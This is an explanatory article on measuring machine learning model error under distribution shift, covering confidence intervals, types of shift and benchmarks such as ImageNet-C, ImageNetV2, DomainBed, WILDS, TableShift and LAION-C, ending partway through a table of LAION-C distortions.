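# Testing machine learning models under distribution shift: benchmarks, error estimates and what they miss

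## What a test set measures and how distributions shift

Distribution shift is any difference between a machine learning model's training data and the data people later use it on. For instance, a model trained on scans from a few hospitals may do worse at a hospital with different machines. Researchers study the problem by testing models on data that resemble the new conditions, and they mostly report the result as an error rate, as they would for any other test. An error rate always refers to some population of cases, so it can change when the population changes, even if the model stays the same.

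### Models, test sets and the reference distribution

A machine learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an answer. If the answers come from a fixed list of categories ("cat", "dog"), the model is a classifier. A training program produces the function by adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers agree well with a training set, a collection of inputs to which people have usually attached the correct answer, or label.

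A model's accuracy on its training set is very weak evidence that it will do well on new examples. A program that memorised every training example and its label would score perfectly, but it would still have to guess the label of a new example. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples, called the test set, and count the model's errors on them. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the statistical reason. The finished model depends on the training examples, so its error on them is a biased estimate of its error on other examples. Because the test examples played no part in producing the model, measuring its error on them is the ordinary problem of estimating an average.

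*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes splitting data into training and test sets as the "one simple trick" of the whole field. A benchmark combines this split with an agreed learning problem, a fixed measure of performance and a public leaderboard. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) calls a benchmark a measurement tool. Its simplest example is MNIST, where the model has to identify the digit in a small greyscale image of handwriting. Current methods get about 99.87% of the test images right.

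We can infer nothing from such a score about digits outside the test set unless we assume that the test examples are random draws from some larger population. The reference distribution is the probability distribution that describes this population. It gives the probability P(X,Y) of each possible pair of an input X and a correct answer Y. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same assumption about the question sets that researchers use to test language models, and says openly that the "super-population" of questions is hypothetical, infinite and unseen.

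### Error probability and its estimate

To turn "how often is the model wrong" into a number, give each answer a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The error probability of a model f is the expected value of that loss under the reference distribution:

error probability = E[loss(f(X), Y)] = P(f(X) ≠ Y).

The two expressions are equal because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the share of 1s. Nobody can observe this error rate directly, but the number of wrong answers on the test set divided by the number of test examples, n, is an estimate of it.

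A classifier that reads road signs and gets 29 of 1,000 test photographs wrong has a test error of 2.9%. Another 1,000 photographs from the same population would have given a slightly different count. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of photographs. Here it is √(0.029 × 0.971 / 1,000), or about 0.53 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9% to 3.9%. The 95% means that if someone drew many test sets of this size and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error probability. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people commonly misread it as a 95% chance that this particular interval contains it.

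The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* estimates that, with no assumption about the model's error rate, a test set needs about 2,500 examples for one standard deviation to equal one percentage point, and 10,000 for two standard deviations to equal one point. A guarantee that doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation needs about 15,000. Many popular test sets have 10,000 examples, and thousands of papers a year report improvements of a point or less.

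The simple interval also fails when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. A model that answers every test question correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval has no width, even though its true accuracy is still uncertain. The Wilson interval avoids this by, in effect, adding about two imaginary successes and two failures to the data. For the road signs, the Wilson interval is 2.0% to 4.1%, close to the simple one. The difference is larger when there are few examples. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) describes a classifier that finds 88% of 30 relevant texts, for which the simple interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

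Freiesleben and Zezulka spell out the conditions that a test-set error estimate relies on. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The data become less independent of the model whenever developers look at a test score and then improve the model. Even without that, testing 20 models on the same data gives 20 chances of a misleading result. If each model's 95% confidence interval missed the true error rate independently of the others, the probability of at least one miss would be 64%.

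A lack of independence between test examples is harder to notice. Reading-comprehension tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage tends to get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this on one such test, DROP, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

It can also be unclear what a test score estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST, the US standards agency, released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe. Error probability,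 as defined above, corresponds to generalized accuracy. A bigger test set makes its estimate more precise only for the reference distribution.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Test data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the condition as an equality or inequality between two joint distributions P(X,Y), so that on paper any difference at all makes data OOD. To describe what kind of difference it is, researchers split the joint distribution into factors, which they can do in two ways:

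P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y) is the frequency of each class. P(Y|X) is the probability of each class for a given input, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs within a given class.

In covariate shift, or X-shift, the distribution of the input variables (which statisticians call covariates), P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In a standard example, from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them, which look different but have the same labels.

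Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). For example, more of a clinic's patients have influenza in winter than in summer, but influenza causes the same fever and cough in both seasons. The assumption that P(X|Y) stays the same fits best where the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

Concept shift, or Y|X-shift, means that P(Y|X) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer or different probabilities for the possible answers. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so the correct translation into local usage depends on the region. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. In an extreme case, if everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog" overnight, nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

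These types of shift can overlap. Suppose a cough appears in 90% of influenza patients and 10% of everyone else. If 1% of patients have influenza, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 8%; if 10% do, the probability is 50%. Changing only P(Y) also changed P(Y|X), so by the literal definitions most label shifts are Y|X-shifts too. One convention, used in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), distinguishes them by requiring that concept shift also involve a change in P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class. When the input fully determines the label, a single change can also meet the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift.

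If the training distribution gave cartoons zero probability, then P(Y|X) is undefined for cartoons under that distribution and cannot be compared with its value under the new one. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this makes the usual measures of concept shift ill-defined whenever one distribution contains inputs that the other lacks, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the same argument. The claim that a cartoon cat kept its label therefore rests on what people call cats, not on the training data. Chen and Xia's remedy is to pair each input from one distribution with nearby inputs from the other and compare the answers across the pairs. This gives a usable number, but it depends on the chosen measure of distance between inputs.

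### When the type of shift depends on the recorded variables

The same difference between two populations can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on which variables are recorded. Suppose a model predicts heart disease in two towns where, at a given age, 5% of non-smokers and 15% of smokers have the disease. Town A has 20% smokers and town B has 50%. If the inputs are age and smoking, moving the model from A to B is a pure covariate shift, because the share of smokers changes but the risk for smokers and non-smokers does not. If the only input is age, the risk at that age is 7% in town A and 10% in town B, so P(Y|X) changes and the move is a concept shift.

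Missing columns of this sort seem to be common in practice. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on US census records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and they attributed 89% of the drop to Y|X-shift, using their method for decomposing such losses. When they changed only the mix of ages within California, accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and they attributed none of the drop to Y|X-shift. They conjecture that economic and political conditions, which the census form does not record, differ between places but hold fairly steady within one state. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the larger version of the study, covers 172 pairs of distributions from 8 datasets and again finds that Y|X-shifts are the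 most common type.

Liu and colleagues expect images to differ from tabular data because the pixels usually contain most of what a person needs to name the object. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also contrasts vision, where human labels are consistent from picture to picture and X-shifts dominate, with tabular data, where Y|X-shifts dominate.

Recording more variables often helps, and Liu and colleagues recommend looking for the missing variable that makes the relation stable again. But in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) describe a case where an extra variable adds concept shift. They measure shift in bits, as the information that an example carries about whether it came from the training data, and show that this total is exactly the sum of a covariate part and a concept part. In their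 case the input has two components. Using both leaves some concept shift, dropping one removes it entirely, and dropping the other can make it worse. The type of a shift therefore depends on the choice of variables as well as on the two distributions.

### The same model in clear weather and in fog

Return to the road-sign classifier with its 29 errors. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 test photographs show clear weather, with 19 errors among them, and 50 show fog, with 10 errors. The model is wrong on 2% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, and its overall error is the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each condition is:

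0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.9% + 1.0% = 2.9%.

Now move the same classifier to a coast where half of all photographs have fog in them:

0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 20% = 1% + 10% = 11%.

The error has nearly quadrupled, although the model has not changed. It rises by 1.8 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of foggy pictures. This is covariate shift, since fog makes a stop sign harder to read without making it a different sign. It is also what *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift, in which the groups in the data stay the same and only their proportions change. If the authorities instead gave an existing sign a new meaning, that would be concept shift, and errors would jump even in perfect weather, on pictures identical to the old ones.

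Reweighting the old test result from 2.9% to 11% assumes that fog on the coast resembles fog in the test set. Thicker fog would raise the 20% error rate on foggy images. The sampling error is also larger than the original interval suggests, because the 20% comes from just 50 photographs and has a Wilson interval of 11% to 33%. Even if the 2% for clear images were exact, the error on the coast could be anywhere from under 7% to over 17%. A test set large enough to estimate the error to within about one percentage point in one climate can therefore give a much less precise estimate in another.

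The error probability is a sum over all possible cases, each contributing its probability times its loss. Someone must first decide, among other things, which cases to include. If the reference distribution contains no snowy pictures, they have weight zero, and the model's answers on them cannot change the 2.9%. Anglin's 88% comes from a deliberate choice of this kind. It is a recall figure, calculated only over the texts that human readers marked as relevant.

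The measured error also depends on the weights, here 95% and 5%, which come from whoever collected the photographs or decided what the collection should represent. Finally, it depends on what counts as an error, which is determined by the labels and the loss. The labels usually record human judgement. Where experts may reasonably disagree, Anglin notes, an analyst may prefer to report agreement between human and machine and leave open which was right. With a loss of 0 or 1, a misread stop sign and a misread parking notice each add 1 to the count, regardless of severity.

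## How benchmarks build shifted test data

Reweighting the road-sign test from 5% fog to 50% took only arithmetic because the test set already contained foggy photographs. Otherwise, someone would have had to find or make some. A shifted benchmark supplies such data, with labels and a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare models on the same test. Its designers change some features of the original data and try to keep the rest fixed. How well they do this determines how confidently a drop in score can be attributed to the intended changes.

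Most well-known benchmarks create shifted test data in one of four ways. Their designers distort existing test images, collect a new test set using the original collection procedure, exclude an entire data source from training, or use records in which the hospital, year or population actually changed.

### Distorting existing images: ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and for years it was the standard test of image classifiers. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of artificial damage, including electronic noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images. Each kind comes in five strengths, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. The damage changes the pixels but not the objects or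 their labels. This is covariate shift as long as a person could still name the object. That is less certain at the highest strengths, since Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the damage as ranging from negligible to pulverizing.

Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so in a plain average of error rates the hardest kinds of damage would count the most. The benchmark therefore divides each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s,c) is the error rate on damage of kind c at strength s, the corruption error of a model is

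CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] for the model ÷ [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] for AlexNet.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

A model can have a low mCE just because it is more accurate on undamaged photographs. Suppose its error rates at the five strengths of fog are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. These add up to 300, and AlexNet's add up to 375, so the model's corruption error is 300/375, or 80%. If the model is wrong on 24% of undamaged photographs and AlexNet on 44%, fog adds 300 − 5 × 24 = 180 percentage points to the model's total and 375 − 5 × 44 = 155 to AlexNet's. The relative corruption error is 180/155, or 116%. The model makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet does, but fog reduces its accuracy more.

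The real results were similar. ResNet-50, which is much more accurate than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better network designs had barely changed robustness itself. A few designs did better on both measures (ResNeXt-50 had a relative mCE of 88.6%). These scores are now dated, but the distinction between how well a model performs under shift and how much performance it loses applies to every later benchmark.

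The mCE also counts frost, fog and pixelation equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over kinds of damage, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, but the benchmark doesn't include those frequencies. Equal weighting is suitable for comparing models, but it means the mCE is not an error probability in the sense of the previous section and does not predict how often a model will fail in a particular place.

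The score is also a useful measure of robustness only if the damage is new to the model. Earlier studies had found that training on one type of blur did not protect a network against other types, so a developer who trained on the 15 test corruptions could get a good mCE but learn little about how the model handles other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and supply four extra corruptions for tuning. The huge collections of web images used to train some models may contain much of this damage anyway, a concern that motivated a later benchmark, LAION-C.

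### Collecting the data again: ImageNetV2

Test data can shift even when nobody damages the images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to avoid a shift by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could when they built a new test set, ImageNetV2. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions in the original task format. Only the particular photographs were supposed to differ. The benchmark compares ordinary accuracy on the old and new test sets.

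With 10,000 new images, chance alone should have moved a model's accuracy by about one percentage point up or down, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. In a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten categories, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Write S and S′ for the old and new test sets, D and D′ for the distributions behind them, and L for the error on each. Then

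L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The last bracket is sampling error on the new images, which is far too small to explain the drop. The bracket L(S) − L(D) measures how much researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over years of reuse. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. They came after the most tuning, so they should have lost the most if tuning were the cause. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed (a later section covers this pattern). Tuning could still explain a drop of the same size in every model, but these results make the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions, the leading explanation.

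A further experiment showed how easily such a difference can arise. The researchers knew what fraction of workers had picked each candidate photograph as an example of its category. They built three test sets from the same pool, all with checked labels, and varied only how high that fraction had to be for a photograph to be included.

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
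|---|---|---|
| To match the popularity of the original test images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked the photograph | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most popular in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of selection rule changed accuracy by about 14 percentage points, roughly the gap between the worst and best post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study. Accuracy on ImageNet-like photographs therefore depends on how obvious the photographs are required to be.

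Oddly, the set matched for popularity still produced the largest drop, 11.8 points, even though workers picked its images slightly more often than the original ones (73% against 71%). Noise may be one reason, since each task had as few as ten workers. If Flickr candidates are generally worse examples of their category than the original ImageNet pictures, a candidate that seven out of ten workers picked is more likely to have reached that share by chance than an original picture with the same share. Matching on the observed share would then let in harder images and cause part of the drop.

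### Leaving out a domain: DomainBed

A domain is a set of examples with a common origin, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. When a dataset spans several domains, researchers can train a model on all but one and test it on the one they left out, then repeat this for each domain and average the accuracies. The task and the list of categories stay fixed while the source of the images changes. PACS, for instance, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Training uses no data from the test domain, not even unlabelled images.

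Most of the many training methods invented for this problem try to make the model rely on features that work equally well in every training domain, usually by adding a penalty to the training loss. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training examples and ignores which domain each one came from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, using a testbed they called DomainBed. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and test domain, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

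Under equal conditions, ERM averaged 67.0% on the left-out domains and the specialised methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%, so their apparent advantage disappeared. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the datasets, with 85.7% on PACS, for example, compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM scored higher because of a larger network, careful tuning and heavier data augmentation, meaning training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images. All three were standard and might also have improved the specialised methods in the earlier papers.

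The comparison also depended on how to choose a method's settings without looking at the test domain, a question many earlier papers had skipped. The averages above come from settings that did best on held-back data from the training domains. The choice matters most on Colored MNIST, a tinted version of MNIST in which the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to another. ERM got 52.0% and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) got 51.8% when settings were chosen on the training domains. Choosing them on data from the test domain itself raised ERM to 58.5% and IRM to 70.2%. So IRM can help there, but a user with no data from the new domain would not have found the settings that make it work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

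*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests why the penalties perform poorly. A bound on the error in a new domain has two parts, the error on the training domains and the gap between the training and new domains. A penalty is meant to reduce the gap, but minimising it together with the training error can leave the training error higher than necessary, which lowers accuracy in every domain. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error, and its experiments support the explanation.

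The DomainBed paper acknowledges that the benchmark is partly artificial, since someone who needed to classify cartoons would simply label a few. It also asks whether ERM's result is "as good as it gets" or just as bad as every other method's, and suggests that hospitals and cities would make better domains than drawing styles.

### Recording real changes: WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten such datasets with help from people who work in each field. In every dataset, the prediction task stays the same between training and testing, but the recorded circumstances differ. The metric also varies by dataset, since it reflects what matters in the application. Seven of the ten show the range, with all results given as percentages for standard models with ordinary training.

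| Task | What differs in the test | Score | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tumour tissue in slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find wheat heads in field images | Country | Accuracy, averaged over photo sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Year and world region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
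| Flag toxic comments | Social group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Predict star ratings from reviews | Reviewer | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Complete program code | Code repository | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The species task uses macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, because ecologists care most about the rare ones. For comments and reviews, the ID column shows the average score over everyone, and the OOD column shows the score for those on whom the model performs poorly.

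The table's ID column uses two kinds of comparison. The usual one tests a single model on held-back training data and on the shifted data, then subtracts the scores, but the gap may partly reflect harder test data. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and densely packed heads are difficult to find even for a model trained on that region. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second wheat model on a mixture that included images from the test countries and ran both models on test-country images. Because the test data are the same and only the training data differ, the 13.7-point gap measures the performance lost by not training on those countries. For the tumour slides, the table uses the usual comparison, so part of the 22.9-point gap could come from a difference in difficulty.

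The average performance drop in WILDS is also a poor guide to the average drop in practice, because Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the shift caused a large drop. They examined and left out others where it did not, including object recognition for driving in new locations and sentiment classification of restaurant and shop reviews by new Yelp users. This selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to stimulate better methods.

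### Worst-group accuracy

Several of these scores look only at the part of the population where the model does worst. Divide the test data into groups, compute the accuracy within each, and take the lowest. This is the worst-group accuracy. It can fall while the average rises. Take 1,000 comments, of which 900 mention no religion and 100 mention one, and compare two versions of a filter:

| | No religion mentioned (900) | Religion mentioned (100) | Average | Worst group |
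|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 810 right (90%) | 80 right (80%) | 89.0% | 80% |
| New filter | 873 right (97%) | 60 right (60%) | 93.3% | 60% |

The new filter classifies 63 more comments correctly in the large group and 20 fewer in the small one. Its average accuracy is higher, but it is much worse for people who write about religion.

Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on average accuracy when only the sizes of the groups change, because a weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest value. The guarantee fails if the comments within a group change, and it does not cover unrecorded groups.

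The toxic-comment dataset in WILDS groups comments by whether they mention any of eight demographic groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people. It splits each group into toxic and non-toxic comments and reports the lowest accuracy among the 16 resulting subgroups. Average accuracy was 92.2%, and the lowest subgroup accuracy was 56.0%. The lowest accuracy also varied more across repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points against 0.1 for the average, partly because it is based on far fewer comments.

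This dataset was the one clear success for specialised training in WILDS. Group DRO, a method that concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On eight of the ten datasets, ordinary training scored higher than every specialised method Koh and colleagues tried on that dataset. Specialised training may have helped here because the badly served groups were already in the training data and could be given more weight, which isn't possible for a hospital with no training examples.

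### Tables of records: TableShift

Most of the benchmarks so far use images or text, although hospitals, banks and governments mostly keep their data in tables. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, built 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public records. Each task keeps the question and the columns the same but tests on kinds of people or institutions missing from the training data. The main score is the shift gap, which is accuracy on the new population minus accuracy on the old one. For well-tuned standard models, the gap ranged from −1.25 points for predicting income in another region to −34.49 points for predicting whether pupils at schools outside the training data would answer their next question correctly. Like WILDS, TableShift includes only tasks that have a gap.

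Gardner and colleagues tried 19 methods, and none consistently beat gradient-boosted decision trees, a long-established technique for tables. Some of the methods designed for robustness shrank the gap, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the old population while accuracy on the new one stayed about the same. A model that goes from 85% to 75% has a gap of 10 points, and one that goes from 79% to 75% has a gap of 4. Judged by the gap alone, the second model would seem better, although both are equally accurate on the new population.

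The gap was largest where the frequency of the "yes" answer changed most, with a correlation of about 0.7. It had no clear relation to the study's measure of concept shift. This seems to conflict with the census results of Liu, Wang and colleagues, which pointed mostly to concept shift. The two findings may be partly compatible, since most label shifts are also concept shifts under the literal definitions. The studies also used different datasets and measures of shift, and Gardner and colleagues call part of their analysis exploratory. The causes of losses on tabular data are therefore less settled than either study alone would suggest.

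### Changes before and during a task: LIBERO-Pro2.0

Unlike a classifier, which is finished once it answers, a robot acts, observes the result and acts again, so the world can also change while it is working. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose describing any such shift by what changed (for example, what the system observes or how its actions affect the surroundings) and whether it changed between training and use or during use. In the published benchmarks and small simulations they examined, the ranking of methods depended on what had changed, and no method always ranked first.

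*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) groups shifts for robot arms by when they occur. It modifies LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, on which many systems now succeed almost every time. It adds 22 static shifts, which are set up before the robot starts and then follow fixed rules, and 20 runtime shifts, which occur partway through the task. For example, a static shift might place the basket somewhere unusual, and the matching runtime shift would move it while the robot is carrying the can. The goal and the test for success stay the same. The benchmark reports the average success rate across shifts and the drop from the success rate on the unmodified tasks.

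All 17 robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, did much worse under shift. Success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% on the unmodified tasks, from 33.9% to 71.2% under static shifts, and from 35.3% to 81.8% under runtime shifts. The average drop under runtime shifts was 26.5 points. Their ranking also changed. FastWAM beat π0.5 on the unmodified tasks, 97.8% to 93.3%, but trailed it under runtime shifts, 70.1% to 73.8%.

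Results under static shifts, which are present from the start, were a poor guide to results under runtime shifts, which occur during the task. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the receiving object started in an unfamiliar position, but 29.2% of the time when the object moved during the task. With camera changes, it did better under the runtime shift (60.8%) than the static one (6.3%). Averages hide such differences, including those between policies. Under one static shift in how the robot carries out its commands, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of attempts, while the other two succeeded in 71.7% and 86.7%.

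Five policies each succeeded at least 69% of the time under either of two static shifts, but at most 12.9% of the time under both together. For π0.5, the separate rates were 70.0% and 92.5%. If the two shifts caused failures independently, about 65% of attempts should have succeeded under both, but only 12.5% did. However, the pair of shifts may have made most of the tasks impossible. The benchmark has eight evaluation tasks, and a policy that always succeeds on one and always fails on the other seven scores exactly 12.5%. All five policies scored close to that. Human reviewers checked 335 evaluation set-ups, one short of eight tasks times 42 single shifts, so they do not seem to have checked combinations.

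These results bear only indirectly on whether DomainBed's finding still holds, because nobody in this study reran DomainBed's methods. Two of the 17 policies came from work aimed at robustness. They averaged 55.9% and 54.8% under static shifts, well below the leaders, but they also differ from the leaders in other ways. Two versions of one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, allow a closer comparison. The version with extra training on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier robustness benchmark, scored 59.2% under static shifts, compared with 59.3% for the version without it. Taken with TableShift, the evidence up to 2026 still gives no reason to expect a method labelled robust to beat good ordinary training on a new shift.

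LIBERO-Pro2.0 trained π0.5 on the shifts themselves, using ten demonstrations on each of eight tasks, covering five families of shift. It then tested the model on different tasks with the same families of shift. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a displaced camera, success reached only 20.8%. ImageNet-C discourages training on the kinds of shift used in the test, but doing so is sensible for a developer who knows which changes to expect.

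### Separate scores for quality and stability: ControlledShifts

Driving software has to predict where nearby road users will go. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictors without collecting new data. It divides about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from the company Waymo differently for each test. One function describes every scene by some property, and another holds back the scenes at one extreme for testing. The training and test scenes therefore differ in that property but have the same source and format.

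The researchers built three shifted test sets, each based on a different property of the scenes. The first contains the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, whom the researchers then delete because a good predictor should not depend on them. The second contains the 15% that score highest for potential danger, and the third contains scenes with unusual road layouts. A random split serves as the control.

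Navarro and colleagues report two scores, both of which are ratios of errors:

ratio = reference's error ÷ model's error.

They compute the ratio on familiar scenes and again on held-back scenes, multiply the two and take the square root. A model with half the reference's error on familiar scenes and the same error on the others would get √(2 × 1), or about 1.41. They then average over five measures of error. For quality, the reference is a naive predictor that sees only the past path of the vehicle itself. For stability, the reference is the same model under the random split, so a score below 1 means that the shift made it worse. Averaging their published scores over the three tests gives:

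| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The rankings by stability and accuracy are nearly the reverse of each other. The naive predictor is the most stable of the five because it is by far the least accurate, so its accuracy has little room to fall. TableShift's shrinking gaps can mislead in the same way, but the problem is easier to see here because both measures are reported.

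The stability score can mislead because it compares errors on different sets of scenes, and some sets are easier than others. Under the split by road layout, the naive predictor's average error at the end of the predicted path fell to about 8 metres, from between 10 and 11 under the random split, and its stability rose to 1.19. The held-back roads were mostly long and straight, which made paths easier to predict, so the higher score did not mean the predictor had become robust. Koh and colleagues had warned against confusing shift with difficulty, and their remedy of judging both models on the same test data would also apply here. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per split, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

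The quality score gives equal weight to five measures, most of which concern distance from the true path. On the split by potential danger, Wayformer had the highest quality score, 3.26, but its predicted paths came within 25 centimetres of another road user in 6.6% of the held-back scenes, compared with 5.3% for the naive predictor and 3.2% for AutoBot.

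## When test data count as out-of-distribution

Whether a test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the data the model was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich blurred ImageNet photographs for ImageNet-C, and the blur was new to the models they tested, which had been trained on ImageNet's undamaged pictures. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen plenty of blur. A benchmark can therefore stop being OOD when developers switch to a larger training set.

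CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from web images and their captions. Open versions of it use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched both LAION-400M and ImageNet's training set for near-duplicates of test images. In ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings built to be out-of-distribution for ImageNet, only 0.04% of the images had a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set, but 3.1% had one in LAION-400M. The reverse was true of ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs, of which 2.67% had a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set and 0.14% had one in LAION-400M.

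"Different from the training data" also has a weak and a strong meaning. In the weak, literal sense, any difference between the two distributions is enough, so a test set made up entirely of blurred photographs is OOD relative to LAION, even though LAION contains some blurred photographs. The strong meaning requires that the training data contain almost no examples of the kind being tested. Tests of generalisation need the strong meaning, because otherwise a model may do well only because it was trained on similar images.

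### LAION-C and its six distortions

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer meets the strong condition for models trained on web data. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. They think such collections probably contain every realistic kind of corruption, so they built their replacement from six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. The last two columns of the table give one large model's accuracy before and after extra training on these distortions.

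| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small tiles, each a different picture of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws it as bent vertical line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts segments and colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares in a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |
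| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

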